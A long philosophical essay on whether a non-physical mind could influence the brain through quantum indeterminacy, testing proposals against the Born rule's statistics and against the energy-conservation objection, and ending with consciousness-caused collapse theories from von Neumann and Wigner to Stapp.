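Randolph Clarke has pointed out that probabilistic laws do not require an exact result from any finite number of trials, and Masi (2024) starts from this remark in *Quantum Indeterminacy and Libertarian Panpsychism*. Clarke is right that even a hundred lefts in a row would not contradict the Born rule. But the more events there are, the smaller the shift in probability that chance variation can hide. A shift from 50 to 50.5 per cent would be hard to detect in 10,000 events, but in a million events a shift would have to be as small as 50.05 per cent to be equally hard to detect. A person who faces only a hundred truly open decisions in a lifetime could choose one way 55 times without the result looking unusual. If everyone had that lean, a researcher could easily detect it by pooling the decisions of a few thousand people.

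*Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* makes the related claim that Pereboom's argument succeeds if the laws are deterministic and fails if they are statistical. Under deterministic laws, a free agent would have to hit on the one permitted action every time, while statistical laws permit every individual choice. But Pereboom's worry is about the total, and it is unclear why the total should be near 3,200 if the agent pays no attention to it.

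Kastner (2016), in *The Born Rule and Free Will*, denies that a free agent has to be lawless and suggests that quantum theory may be just the kind of theory that could give free choice a place among the laws of nature. Conforming to statistics need not threaten freedom. If about a third of the passengers at a station take the stairs every morning, nobody concludes that some force is pushing them, because the figure describes what they choose. Similarly, the Born rule might describe what agents do without making them do it.

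The comparison with the station helps, but it is incomplete. The proportion of passengers who take the stairs is stable because their reasons are stable, and it changes if the escalator breaks down. The Born probability, however, depends on the quantum state. To remove the coincidence, Kastner's defenders need to explain why the proportions that result from agents' reasons should match the probabilities given by the quantum state.

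In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin explain why inclinations match probabilities by saying that a mental state has a double function. As a disposition, it determines the probabilities of certain actions, and as something felt, it consists of inclinations or emotions. On this view, a cook with a strong inclination to put a dish down is in a state that makes that action highly probable. The inclination matches the probability because they are two sides of the same state. But the physical state has already fixed the odds, and the inclination does not change them. The same would be true if the state had fixed the action itself, so the explanation gives the mind a role without relying on quantum indeterminism.

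*Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems* (2026) builds on Kastner's paper and concludes that living things need not be "slaves to the Born rule". The 2026 paper does not yet explain how a cell senses the information in a quantum system or brings about the measurement it needs. A footnote suggests that an act of volition must produce any outcome that no law determines. If so, every atom that decays in a rock would also involve an act of volition, and the argument would not support the cook's case in particular.

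Another reply is that brains never return to exactly the same state, so nobody can collect the statistics that Pereboom talks about. Runyan (2018), in *Agent-causal libertarianism*, objects that Pereboom assumes a fixed probability that applies on many occasions, unaffected by what the person does between them, and finds no evidence for this. This is a fair point about the evidence, since a person who has burned a hand is not in the same state the next time.

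A test does not require repeated states, though. No two days have exactly the same weather, yet we can check a forecaster by counting how often it rained on days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, someone who could calculate a probability for each of 10,000 different brain events could add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that occurred. Nobody can do these calculations for a brain, so Runyan's reply protects agent causation from the existing data. But it does not show that an agent could be exempt from the Born rule, which gives a probability for every state, including one that occurs only once.

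### Letters, meaning and compression

Gambini and Pullin's comparison with English text relies on the fact that a sequence of letters can carry a message even when the frequency of each letter is fixed.

But the Born rule covers more than the frequency of each result. If an experimenter prepares each electron afresh in the state "up" and measures it horizontally, the results are also independent of each other. The probability of left followed by right is 1/2 × 1/2, whatever came before. Letters in English are not independent. A q, for example, is almost always followed by a u, so someone who drew letters independently, with the right frequency for each, would get gibberish.

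Kent expresses this requirement in terms of compression. Suppose an experiment has two possible results, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The Shannon entropy of the results, which measures their unpredictability in bits, or binary digits, is

H = −(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.918

The Born rule predicts that a list of N results can be compressed to about NH bits at best. If H is about 0.918, 10,000 results compress to about 9,180 bits. A much shorter description should make us less confident that the probabilities were right. For a fifty-fifty event H is 1, so we should not expect to compress the list at all. In *Randomness?*, Landsman (2019) argues that the link between the Born rule and this kind of randomness is so strict that no deterministic hidden-variable theory matches the rule exactly.

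Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied the same measure to English. Judged only by how often each letter occurs, English has an entropy of about 4.1 bits per letter. But people can often guess the next letter of a text from the ones before it, and in 1951 Shannon used their guesses to estimate that the true figure is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A message of 1,000 letters would therefore take about 1,000 bits to store, compared with about 4,100 if its letters were independent. If quantum events with the frequencies of English letters spelled out such a message, we could compress the list of outcomes to around a quarter of the length that the rule predicts. The probability of this happening by chance is far less than one in 10^700.

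The comparison with English does not work as it stands, but the encrypted picture in Masi's 2023 paper is a better one. Masi shows a symbol next to its encrypted image, which looks like pure noise until someone decodes it with the key. A computer file compressed as far as possible would also work, since it has no patterns left to exploit and yet may contain a novel. Gambini and Pullin are therefore right that a list of results can be random, in the sense of incompressible, and still have a meaning.

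But something in the brain has to decode the message for it to affect the cook. If the key is stored in the cook's nerve cells, anyone with both the key and the list of results could read the message. The results would then be correlated with the rest of the brain, contrary to the Born rule. If the key is not in the brain, the nerve cells receive noise, and the arm moves at random.

The compressed file avoids this difficulty because the decoding program does not have to contain any part of the message. But an ideal program of this kind would turn any string of random digits into plausible English, so chance would work as well as a mind. A mind would contribute something only if it made the text suit the occasion, so that the decoded sentence was about a hot dish when the dish was hot.

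### Choosing the order of events

Masi (2024) proposes that an agent could act freely by choosing the order in which results occur. If ten tosses of a coin give five heads and five tails, rearranging them does not change the frequencies. Masi argues that no physical law prescribes the order, so an agent could choose it without breaking any law. In a double-slit experiment, particles pass through two openings and build up a striped pattern on a screen. Masi describes a computer simulation in which the results of such an experiment determine the steps of another particle. By choosing the order of the results, an agent can guide this particle to a target without changing the pattern.

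The idea develops a thought experiment by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a box of coloured particles that moved according to statistical laws but kept showing a recognisable pattern on its sides. She doubted that whatever produced the pattern would have to violate the laws. More recently, the philosopher Müller simulated such a box and made similar patterns appear repeatedly by moving or recolouring a few particles, without changing the overall statistics.

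We can test the proposal on a particle that steps right whenever an electron comes out right, and left whenever it comes out left. An agent who wants the particle to reach a point fifty steps to the right arranges for fifty rights followed by fifty lefts. The totals are exactly even, but the probability of starting with fifty rights is about one in 10^15, so an agent who did this even twice would reveal that the outcomes were not following their original probabilities.

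A defender could point out that no single walk is less lawful than another, since every particular sequence of a hundred results is equally improbable. But if the particle keeps reaching its target, the sequences that lead there are appearing more often than they should. Masi accepts in a footnote that a sequence of N equally probable binary digits must not appear, on average, more than once in 2^N times. If an agent respects this condition, and every sequence appears exactly as often as it would by chance, then the particle also reaches its target exactly as often as it would by chance.

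Kent has studied laws that bias whole histories in this way. In one of his models, two urns start with five balls each, and at each of twenty steps a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. The numbers would normally fluctuate around five, but Kent adds a rule that favours histories in which one urn steadily empties. The original model allows each move, but the whole path would be so improbable without the extra rule that anyone who saw it would infer a new law. Kent describes such laws as loading the quantum dice collectively, not individually, and treats them as alternatives to standard quantum theory. Proposals in which the mind chooses the order of events therefore also change the probability rule.

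### Reasons that are recorded in the brain

A choice usually matters to the person making it because it fits their reasons. The cook may have reasons to put the dish down, such as the heat and the sight of a nearby table, or to carry on, such as a child standing underneath. The brain registers all of these. Suppose the cook faces this choice 10,000 times, and the registered reasons favour putting the dish down in 5,000 cases and carrying on in the other 5,000. Suppose also that the quantum system that determines the choice is in the same fifty-fifty state every time, and that a mind follows the reasons six times in ten.

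| Recorded reasons favour | Occasions | Lefts expected from the Born rule | Lefts if the mind follows reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the dish down (left) | 5,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Carrying on (right) | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The total is exactly what the Born rule predicts, so the total alone would not reveal the mind's influence. But the standard deviation for 5,000 events is about 35, so each of the two upper rows is fourteen standard deviations from the prediction. The mind has therefore broken the rule while preserving the overall odds.

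*Retrocausal Effects as a Consequence of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics* (2011) uses the contrast between the rows and the total to explain why the ordinary rules work so well. It supposes that each of nature's choices has a reason. Scientists normally don't know the reasons, and averaging over all of them gives the usual probabilities. That may be so for reasons that leave no trace, but a scientist could in principle look up reasons recorded in nerve cells and sort the results by them.

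The alternative is that the recorded reasons change the quantum state. When the dish is hot, ordinary brain processes might put the system into a state where left has a probability of 0.6. The cook then responds to reasons and the Born rule holds. But the physical record has now shifted the odds, and the mind can separately contribute only the choice of outcome within those odds. If the mind made that choice by considering the reasons again, the probability would no longer be 0.6.

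*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) concludes that a system whose conscious contents are in a quantum state cannot use that same state to compare possible actions. An agent has to copy information from its surroundings to form a picture of the world, and then use copies of that picture to work out what would follow from each action. The no-cloning theorem rules out this copying for unknown quantum states. If this is correct, reasons have to exist in the ordinary, copyable form in which nerve cells store information, and a researcher could find them there.

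An interactionist could still appeal to reasons that exist only in a non-physical mind. Such a reason might decide a single case without disturbing any statistics, but it could not guide repeated choices in the same way. If a commitment that left no trace in the brain led the cook to choose left time after time, the results would be correlated, and the correlation would appear in a long enough list. The Born rule therefore leaves room only for a selection between options that the brain has already weighed, made for no reason that anyone could find in the brain or in a pattern of behaviour.

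### Accepting that the odds change

Some authors accept that the mind changes probabilities but argue that this is less objectionable than it sounds. Dimitrijević (2024), in *On the probabilistic character of irreducible mental causation*, compares the mind to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens and closes a tiny door between two containers of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One container gets hotter and the other colder, although the demon does not push any molecule. Dimitrijević argues that a mind could likewise make separate nerve cells fire together more often than would be expected by chance without pushing any particle.

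Suppose that each of ten nerve cells has a one in ten chance of firing in any hundredth of a second. If they fire independently, all ten will fire together in one interval out of 10^10, or about once in three years. A mind could make them fire together in one interval out of twenty and reduce their firing at other times, so that each cell still fired in one interval out of ten. A researcher who recorded one cell at a time would find nothing unusual, but recording all ten together would reveal the effect within seconds. It would be difficult to rule out ordinary connections between the cells as the cause, since nerve cells often fire together because other cells make them.

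This proposal could at least turn out to be true or false. But if the coincidences come from quantum events, the mind would violate the Born rule, because the rule also gives the probability that several events happen together. If they come from the random motion of molecules, the mind would violate the second law of thermodynamics, as Dimitrijević accepts.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that physics leaves several futures open and that the organism decides between them. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) also defends the first claim, and calls universal determinism highly implausible as a description of our universe. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, the philosopher Philip Goff replies to Mitchell that fixed probabilities restrict a free agent as much as fixed outcomes do. He imagines that the Born rule gives him a 90 per cent chance of watering his dragon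 tree. Of a million exact physical duplicates of him, about 900,000 would water it, and another million would give roughly the same figure. Goff thinks there would be no reason to expect such a stable number if the choice were completely up to each duplicate.

His solution, following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, is to reinterpret physical laws as describing what happens when no other causes interfere. The Born rule would then give the probability of an outcome in the absence of mental causes. If a mind intervened and only 600,000 duplicates watered the plant, this would not contradict the law, just as catching a falling vase does not contradict the law of gravity.

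Goff's reinterpretation, on which the Born rule holds only when no mind interferes, removes the logical conflict. But physicists can measure the force of a hand catching a vase and include it in their calculations, whereas a mental cause would be a new kind of item, and we would need evidence that it exists. Goff agrees that this is an empirical question about the brain. The reinterpretation also makes the Born rule less informative, because every experiment that confirmed it would count as a case where no mind interfered, and people could explain away any exception by saying that a mind had. To avoid this, Goff would have to predict when minds interfere and by how much.

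Goff's *Panpsychism and Free Will* extends free choice to particles, a view he calls pan-agentialism. He defends it only on the assumption that free choices without prior causes exist. On this view, particles always follow their inclinations because they are "too stupid to do anything other". People can also respond to what they think they ought to do, and their behaviour then departs from the processes that physics tracks. This account has one kind of causation in all of nature, which is simpler than giving people a special kind. But it still requires human behaviour to depart from those processes, and the claim that particles always follow their inclinations does not make that departure more likely.

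*How Free Will Could Will* (2012) argues that a mind could change the odds of an outcome without changing the Born rule. It accepts that the rule follows from the impossibility of sending signals faster than light. But the rule applies only to a particular measurement, and the paper holds that quantum mechanics does not cover the choice of measurement. The direction of measurement decides whether an electron's result is certain or has even odds, so a mind that could choose the direction would have a lot of influence.

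In a laboratory, however, the orientation of a magnet sets the direction of measurement. In a brain, the direction would depend on how the quantum system interacts with the molecules around it. A mind could change the measurement only by changing something physical, which would be the kind of mental influence on matter we were trying to explain. The proposal preserves the Born rule but not probabilistic closure, because the physical state of the brain would no longer determine the probabilities of what happens there.

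The cognitive scientist Tom Froese has proposed that mental influence shows up as unpredictability. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, include his irruption theory, published in 2023, among the accounts on which consciousness could have real causal power. Froese holds that a researcher who examines only matter will never observe a motive. If motives make a difference, the researcher will see changes that the physical description doesn't explain, so the more a person's motives are involved in the body's activity, the less predictable that activity should be. The proposal has the advantage that unpredictability can be measured.

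The idea that a mind acts by making brain events less predictable does not fit well with the fifty-fifty event in the cook's brain. That event has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for two results, so a mind could not make it any less predictable. Pushing the probability to 52 per cent would lower the entropy, though only to 0.999. If the odds were 90 to 10, the entropy would be 0.47, and a mind could raise it by making the odds more even. Either change would break the Born rule. A rise in the unpredictability of brain signals could also have an ordinary cause, such as more groups of cells becoming active at once. We also need to explain predictable actions, such as the cook's arm going down when the dish is too hot.

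### Whose choice is it?

Even if a mind could settle quantum events without changing their probabilities, it would be unclear whether the result was the person's own doing. Moore illustrates this luck objection in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* with the example of Maddy, who is comfortable on the sofa but would like another beer. Her reasons for getting up and for staying put are equally strong. She gets up, but with the same reasons she might have stayed. Nothing about her explains why she did one rather than the other, so it seems a matter of luck.

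Moore discusses a version in which the undetermined events are physical processes in the brain, such as the opening of the channels that let calcium into the end of a nerve cell. Nobody controls whether an atom in a distant galaxy decays or where an electron across the street is. Moore argues that we have no more control over such events when they happen inside our own skulls, because particles behave the same way everywhere and we cannot find or adjust these processes in ourselves. Without control over these events, we would not control the actions they cause.

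Gambini and Pullin would reject the comparison with the distant atom. On their view, the event in the brain is the outer side of the person's own choice, so there is no separate process for the person to control. This answers part of the objection. But they also say that an animal chooses "randomly", within the probabilistic limits of quantum mechanics, among the behaviours open to it, and the choice is no less random for being the animal's own. They want more than this for people, who are supposed to follow values. If those values are recorded in the brain, they change the probabilities, but the selection that follows is still random.

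Robert Kane, who defends free will without determinism, tries to show that a person can be responsible for an undetermined result. In one of his examples, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an attack in an alley. She tries both to do the right thing by stopping and to get to the meeting. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do and had reasons for. This is a good answer to the idea that an undetermined action must be an accident. But it does not explain why one effort succeeded and the other failed, and if the answer is chance, it seems to be luck that she stopped. Moore concludes that Kane's theory and two others do not overcome this objection, although one reading of Kane looks promising.

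Goff, following the philosopher E. J. Lowe, answers that a choice differs from a random event because it is a response to reasons. Sarah raises her hand after a talk because she has something important to say and recognises this as a reason to speak. Her action has no prior cause, but it is not senseless. Peter van Inwagen had asked what would happen if God rewound the world a thousand times to the moment before a free decision. If Alice told the truth in some replays and lied in others, the proportions would give the probability of each, and her choice would look like chance. Goff and Lowe reply that there is no fact about what would happen in the replays.

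Responding to reasons does distinguish a choice from the decay of an atom, but this answer to the luck objection makes the statistical problem worse. If Sarah raises her hand because she has something important to say, people should raise their hands more often when they have something important to say, and their brains will usually contain a record of what they have to say. Either that record already explains the difference in frequency, by affecting the probability of each action, or the Born rule fails for Sarah's brain. Denying that there are facts about what would happen if her choice were replayed does not help, because we can count how often people in a lecture audience actually raise their hands.

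A compatibilist can say that Sarah raised her hand freely if her own reasons produced the movement through her brain. Whether a quantum event also played a part, and which way it might have gone, would then matter little to whether the action was hers.

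## The objection from conservation of energy

Critics of interactionism have usually objected on grounds of energy rather than probability. If the cook's pain is not physical but helps to start the arm moving, it seems to add new energy. Leibniz made an early version of this objection when he corrected Descartes's account of the pineal gland. He thought the soul could not even turn a particle "without a complete derangement of the laws of Nature".

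The objection is still common. John Searle wrote in 2004 that if the mind is a separate substance, the law of conservation of energy must apparently be false. Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that any change in a particle's path takes energy, and asked where the energy would come from. Mario Bunge predicted that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would collapse if energy were not conserved. Dennett's physics is not quite right, because a force at right angles to a particle's motion changes its direction but not its energy. Such a force does change the particle's momentum, however, as Leibniz saw.

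Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, put the argument in a form that concerns only the brain:

1. If non-physical minds acted on brains, brains would not conserve energy.
2. Brains do conserve energy.
3. Therefore non-physical minds do not act on brains.

The objection applies to non-physical properties that affect the body as well as to souls. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* gives the example of someone who eats a second helping of pizza because it is delicious. If the deliciousness is a non-physical property and the body would not have taken the second helping without it, the same question about energy arises.

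### What conservation requires

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws go together with symmetries. Energy conservation follows if the laws governing a system are the same at all times, and momentum conservation follows if they are the same in all places. A ball of mass m on a spring shows how this works for energy. If the spring has stiffness k and is stretched by a distance x, the energy is

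E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is the ball's speed. If a is its acceleration, the energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = v(ma + kx) + ½x² dk/dt

The first term is zero because ma = −kx by Newton's second law. If the stiffness never changes, the second term is also zero and the energy stays the same. But if something stiffens the spring from 2 units to 4 while it is stretched by 1 unit, the stored energy rises from 1 to 2.

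Cucu and Pitts do a similar calculation for a field, a quantity with a value at every point in space. They use it to test Lowe's 1992 proposal that a mind might alter physical constants, such as the charge on the electron, instead of pushing particles. Lowe hoped that the mind would then not have to create energy. But the calculation gives an extra term of the same form as the one for the spring, so a constant that changes with time breaks energy conservation.

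Noether also proved the converse, that conservation implies symmetry. A human mind would act in one head during one lifetime, so its influence would vary with time and place. The first premise of the objection is therefore correct.

Brains constantly exchange energy with the rest of the body, so it may seem odd to say that they conserve it. But modern physics applies the conservation law to each place separately:

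∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

Here ρ is the density of energy at a point and J is its flow. According to the equation, the energy in any region changes only by flowing across the boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to counting the people in a room, whose number changes only when someone uses a door.

The local conservation law rules out two popular defences of interactionism. The first is that the mind moves energy around the brain without changing the total. But if energy disappeared from one place and reappeared in another without travelling between them, conservation would fail in both places. The second is that mental energy turns into physical energy. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief would make up for the energy of a one-gram object moving at two metres per second. That energy is 0.002 joules, and nobody knows how to assign a corresponding number to a belief.

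### Does the objection assume closure?

In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2019), Pitts accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Noether's theorem gives conservation only where nothing outside the system acts on it in a way that varies with time. The two sides disagree about whether a non-physical mind acts on the brain, and anyone who says that the brain conserves energy without examining it has assumed that no such mind does. Pitts concludes that the objection begs the question. Conservation at every place and time comes very close to implying closure, so it cannot be independent evidence for closure. Lowe thought that physicalists needed an argument that did not mention conservation laws, and took the closure argument to be their attempt at one.

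Pitts and Cucu think interactionists should stop trying to reconcile their view with conservation and accept that energy and momentum are not conserved in the brain when and where a mind acts on it. Contrary to Bunge's fear, this would not make physics collapse. Engineers routinely replace the zero in the local conservation law with a term for whatever adds or removes energy. A term for the mind's influence would be zero in refrigerators and stars and could be tiny in the brain. Opening one ion channel in a nerve cell takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which nobody would notice in the brain's overall use of about 20 joules a second. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield makes a similar point, but adds that interactionists have to give a reason to expect the amounts to be small.

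A physicalist can reply that conservation has held wherever anyone has checked it, and that brains consist of the same kinds of atoms as everything else. Pitts answers that the evidence comes mostly from steam engines and other things that no interactionist expected a mind to affect. Cucu and Pitts concede that exempting the brain from conservation for no reason would be as unreasonable as exempting Venus, but they think the brain is different because there are serious arguments for interactionism. The force of the energy objection therefore depends on how good those arguments are, and anyone who finds them weak has no reason to exempt the brain.

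Cucu and Pitts therefore think the real test is neuroscience, where researchers might find that physical causes leave nothing for a soul to do. They doubt that anyone would show this by measuring energy, since the causes of nerve activity are easier to study directly.

Pitts also describes a difficulty that does not obviously beg the question. Pitts argues that Einstein's general theory of relativity makes things worse for interactionists, although some have hoped it would help them because energy is hard to define in it. In the simplest case, the mind's influence is a single number at each point of space and time, and the equations require that number to be the same everywhere and always. A human mind could meet this condition only by having no influence. Pitts leaves open whether more complicated kinds of influence would face the same restriction.

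### The mean energy of a quantum state

Pitts sets quantum mechanics aside, arguing that it cannot make matters worse for the interactionist. But quantum mechanics changes the question, because a quantum system often has no definite energy. Suppose an electron is in a steady vertical magnetic field, in units where its energy is 1 if its spin is up and 0 if its spin is down. The state "left" is an equal superposition of the two, so its mean energy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. As long as nobody measures the electron, the Schrödinger equation keeps the size of each amplitude the same, so the mean stays at 0.5. But a vertical measurement gives an energy of 0 or 1, never 0.5. If an experimenter measures 10,000 electrons in this state, their total energy will be about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The usual quantum conservation law applies only to these statistics, not to single results.

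This gives interactionists a reply to the energy objection. If a phenomenal cause of the kind described in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* selected "up" or "down" while leaving the probabilities at 1/2, the mean would remain 0.5 and the usual law would hold.

Now suppose the mind raises the probability of "up" to 0.6. The mean becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so each event adds 0.1 units of energy on average. Over 10,000 events the total rises by 1,000, or twenty standard deviations. The average shift per event equals the change in probability multiplied by the difference in energy between the two results. The reply therefore works only if the mind does not change the probabilities, which makes it hard to see what the mind contributes.

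A mind could change the odds without changing the mean energy if both results had the same energy. Suppose a particle is equally likely to go left or right at the same speed. Its momentum is −1 if it goes left and +1 if it goes right, so the mean is 0. If the mind raises the probability of left to 0.6, the mean momentum becomes −0.2, so Leibniz's complaint applies again. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that intentions raise the probability that nerve endings release their chemical signals, and wrote that we could now accept the richness of our experience "without any qualms of conscience that we may be infringing conservation laws". He could be right about energy if release and non-release start from states of equal energy, but the Born rule would still be false.

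Even a mind that respected the Born rule might not preserve the mean energy. Suppose an electron has energy 1 in the state "up" and 0 in the state "down". If someone measures the spin of an "up" electron horizontally, the result is left or right, and both states have a mean energy of 0.5. The electron has lost half a unit on average, although the probabilities followed the Born rule. In a laboratory, the measuring device could absorb the difference. In the GRW theory of spontaneous collapse there is no device, and each localisation tends to increase the particle's energy, because confining a particle to a small region spreads out its momentum.

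Cucu (2020), in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, concludes that interactionists who rely on collapse probably have to choose between a mind that is less free, because its choices must add up to the right distribution of energies, and a world where energy is not conserved even on average. Cucu would give up conservation, as physicists who take GRW seriously already do. But physicists can treat random collapses as a law of nature, and Cucu admits that interactionists cannot treat an independently acting mind that way.

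### Does a measurement change the energy?

The physicists Sean Carroll and Jackie Lodman argue that energy conservation fails in quantum measurements even when no mind is involved. In *Energy Non-conservation in Quantum Mechanics* (2021), they modeled a system and a measuring device simply enough to track all the energy, and found that the device's change in energy need not offset the system's. Our electron shows why. If the device's pointer has the same energy whether it indicates "up" or "down", the device ends with the same energy either way, but the electron has gone from a mean energy of 0.5 to either 0 or 1.

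In a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, Carroll accepts that one can avoid this conclusion by denying that the mean is the system's real energy, but then almost no quantum state has a definite energy. In the many-worlds interpretation, the mean over all branches stays the same. The branches with energy 1 and energy 0 each have a weight of 1/2, so the mean is still 0.5, but an observer in either branch would see the energy change.

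Carroll and Lodman also propose an experiment in which one particle sits in a trap in a magnetic field while another flies past and becomes entangled with it. Measuring the second particle would then change the state of the first, and possibly its energy. Carroll was not sure whether anyone could carry this out. Summhammer (2022), in *Comment on "Energy Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics"*, objects that Carroll and Lodman ignore the effect on the passing particle, whose motion would change enough to offset the trapped particle's change in energy. If so, the experiment would not show a violation of energy conservation, but the mean energy of our electron would still jump when someone measured it.

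Collins and Popescu (2024), in *Conservation Laws For Every Quantum Measurement Outcome*, think the jump appears only because the analysis leaves out whatever prepared the system. They consider a particle moving on a circle whose angular momentum, the amount of its rotation, is in an equal superposition of −1 and 1. To put a particle at rest into this state, another object has to give it some rotation. This leaves the two slightly entangled, so if a measurement gives 1, the other object has on average 1 unit less than it started with, and if it gives −1, 1 unit more. Collins and Popescu show that total angular momentum is therefore the same in every case, and argue that the result holds for other conserved quantities.

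If it also holds for energy, a mind that left the probabilities alone would not disturb the energy balance even in a single event. A mind that raised the probability of "up" to 0.6 would add 0.1 units to the electron on average, and the object that prepared the electron would lose the same amount. The total would be unchanged, but energy would have disappeared from one place and appeared in another without travelling between them, which the local law forbids. With the probabilities at 1/2, the average energy in each place is the same whether or not anyone measures the electron. So changing the probabilities breaks the local law even if Collins and Popescu are right.

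### Mohrhoff's complaint

In *The Physics of Interactionism*, Ulrich Mohrhoff defends the possibility that a non-physical mind acts on matter, but thinks interactionists should not rely on quantum chance. He argues, as Pitts does, that the energy objection fails because conservation presupposes closure. Interactionists who answer the objection by appealing to quantum mechanics deny closure but insist that the laws of physics are never broken. Mohrhoff thinks this concedes too much, because those laws describe how matter behaves when nothing non-physical acts on it.

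Suppose many people with identical brains intend to flex their right index finger, and the finger moves every time. If the intention made a difference, some nerve endings must have released their chemical signals more or less often than in identical brains without that intention. The intention has then changed a frequency that the laws of physics determine. Mohrhoff adds that influences that cancel out across a group are not causes, because a cause must make a difference every time it occurs.

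This is a strong argument against Eccles, who wanted intentions to change the odds without breaking the laws. It is weaker against Gambini and Pullin, who could reply that the cause is the particular choice, and that another person with an identical brain may choose differently. But then the intention to move a finger would not reliably move it, and reliable control of the body is much of what an interactionist wants to explain.

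Mohrhoff proposes that the mind alters the electromagnetic forces between particles in the body. Nuclear forces have too short a range to affect nerve signals, and gravity is far weaker than electromagnetism. The gravitational attraction between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than the electrical force between them. If Mohrhoff is right, Maxwell's equations do not fully account for the electromagnetic field in a living brain. Researchers could in principle look for a field in a nerve cell that the nearby charges did not explain. But Mohrhoff argues that no mathematical law could describe the mind's contribution, because the mind has no position in space. Researchers therefore cannot use his proposal to predict how strong such a field would be or when it would appear.

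## Consciousness as the cause of collapse

If a mind picks the results of quantum events, it must either leave their probabilities unchanged or break the Born rule. The measurement problem suggests another role for the mind. Textbooks don't make clear what counts as a measurement, and a few physicists have proposed that a measurement takes place when someone becomes conscious of the result. Consciousness would then cause the collapse, while chance could still decide the result.

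Suppose the cook's brain enters an equal superposition of a state that leads to putting the hot dish down and a state that leads to carrying on. If the feeling of heat triggers a collapse, the feeling has a real effect, because without the collapse neither action would definitely have happened. But the cook still puts the dish down in only half of such cases, as often as if something without feelings had triggered the collapse. For the feeling to make putting the dish down more likely, the mind must also influence the result of the collapse.

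### From von Neumann to Wigner

The idea grew out of John von Neumann's 1932 mathematical treatment of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann called the abrupt change that comes with a measurement process 1, and the smooth change that follows the Schrödinger equation process 2. He then asked where process 1 should enter the chain from the electron to the observer. We could treat only the electron as a quantum system, or we could also include the detector, then the observer's eyes, nerves and brain, until only the observer's "abstract ego" remains outside. Von Neumann showed, at least in idealised cases, that this choice does not change the predictions for what the observer sees.

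This result does not show that consciousness causes collapse, because if we can draw the boundary anywhere, the mathematics gives no reason to place it at the mind rather than the detector. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) point out that von Neumann never clearly identified measurement with conscious perception, and that he called the position of the boundary "arbitrary to a very large extent". Fritz London and Edmond Bauer were more explicit in 1939, writing that the observer's consciousness played an essential role.

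Eugene Wigner gave the idea its best-known form in 1961. He imagined a friend who watches a detector while Wigner waits to ask what the friend saw. If the Schrödinger equation applies to the friend as it does to an atom, the friend is in a superposition of "saw left" and "saw right" until Wigner asks. Wigner thought this was absurd because it implied that his friend had been in "a state of suspended animation". He concluded that the equations of quantum mechanics cannot be linear for conscious beings.

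Most people would agree that the friend had one definite experience, but pilot-wave theory and the GRW theory also account for this without giving consciousness a special role. Wigner's argument is a good reason to think that something is missing from the Schrödinger equation if only one result occurs, but a much weaker reason to think that the missing item is consciousness.

The philosopher David Albert raised another objection in 1992. On Wigner's proposal, we cannot know how a physical system will behave unless we know exactly which systems are conscious, and Wigner offered no definition of consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen reply that researchers have begun to develop mathematical theories of consciousness, any of which could supply the missing criterion.

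### Does collapse need a non-physical mind?

In *Quantum Mechanics and Dualism*, Barrett explains why the measurement problem tempts people towards dualism. If collapses are real, a strict division between minds and bodies provides a natural rule for when they occur. If collapses never occur, the same division could explain why an observer has a definite experience even though their brain is in a superposition and contains no definite record of the result.

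In *A Quantum-Mechanical Argument for Mind–Body Dualism*, Barrett makes the stronger claim that any formulation of quantum mechanics that meets a fairly weak set of demands on what it should explain requires a strong dualism. The main reason is the preferred-basis problem. We can write the electron's state "up" as a sum of "left" and "right", or of the two results for almost any other direction, and nothing in the state marks one of these sums as special. A theory with definite results has to specify which alternatives become definite. A dualist can answer that experiences do. Barrett accepts that we could avoid this dualism by dropping one of the demands, but warns that we might then need a division within the physical world that is at least as objectionable.

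Pilot-wave theory seems to contain such a division, since it adds particles to the wave and gives their positions a special status. Whether this is as bad as adding minds is a matter of judgement. In its favour, physicists have an equation for how the particles move, and nobody has one for minds. The dualism without collapse also does little to explain mental causation, because a definite experience in the mind would not move any matter.

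Chalmers and McQueen argue that consciousness-collapse theories need not be dualist. If consciousness is a complex physical property, there could be a physical law by which it triggers collapse. They also point out that the usual objections are circular. Physicists tend to reject the idea that consciousness causes collapse because it sounds dualist, while philosophers tend to reject dualism because physics supposedly leaves no room for a non-physical cause. Someone who defends the two ideas together can answer both groups, since collapse seems to leave room for such a cause. Papineau's evidence from physiology does little to help the critics, because a collapse that obeys the Born rule would not look like a special force.

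### Stapp's questions to nature

Henry Stapp turned von Neumann's scheme into a theory of voluntary action. In *Mental Causation*, he agrees that quantum randomness "provides no opening for mental causation", since random results are independent of what anyone intends. He thinks the mind can act through the choice of measurement, which he believes nothing physical determines. An experimenter who measures an electron's spin vertically is in effect asking whether it is up, and gets a yes or no with probabilities given by the Born rule. Stapp holds that our minds put such questions to our own brains and choose when to ask them.

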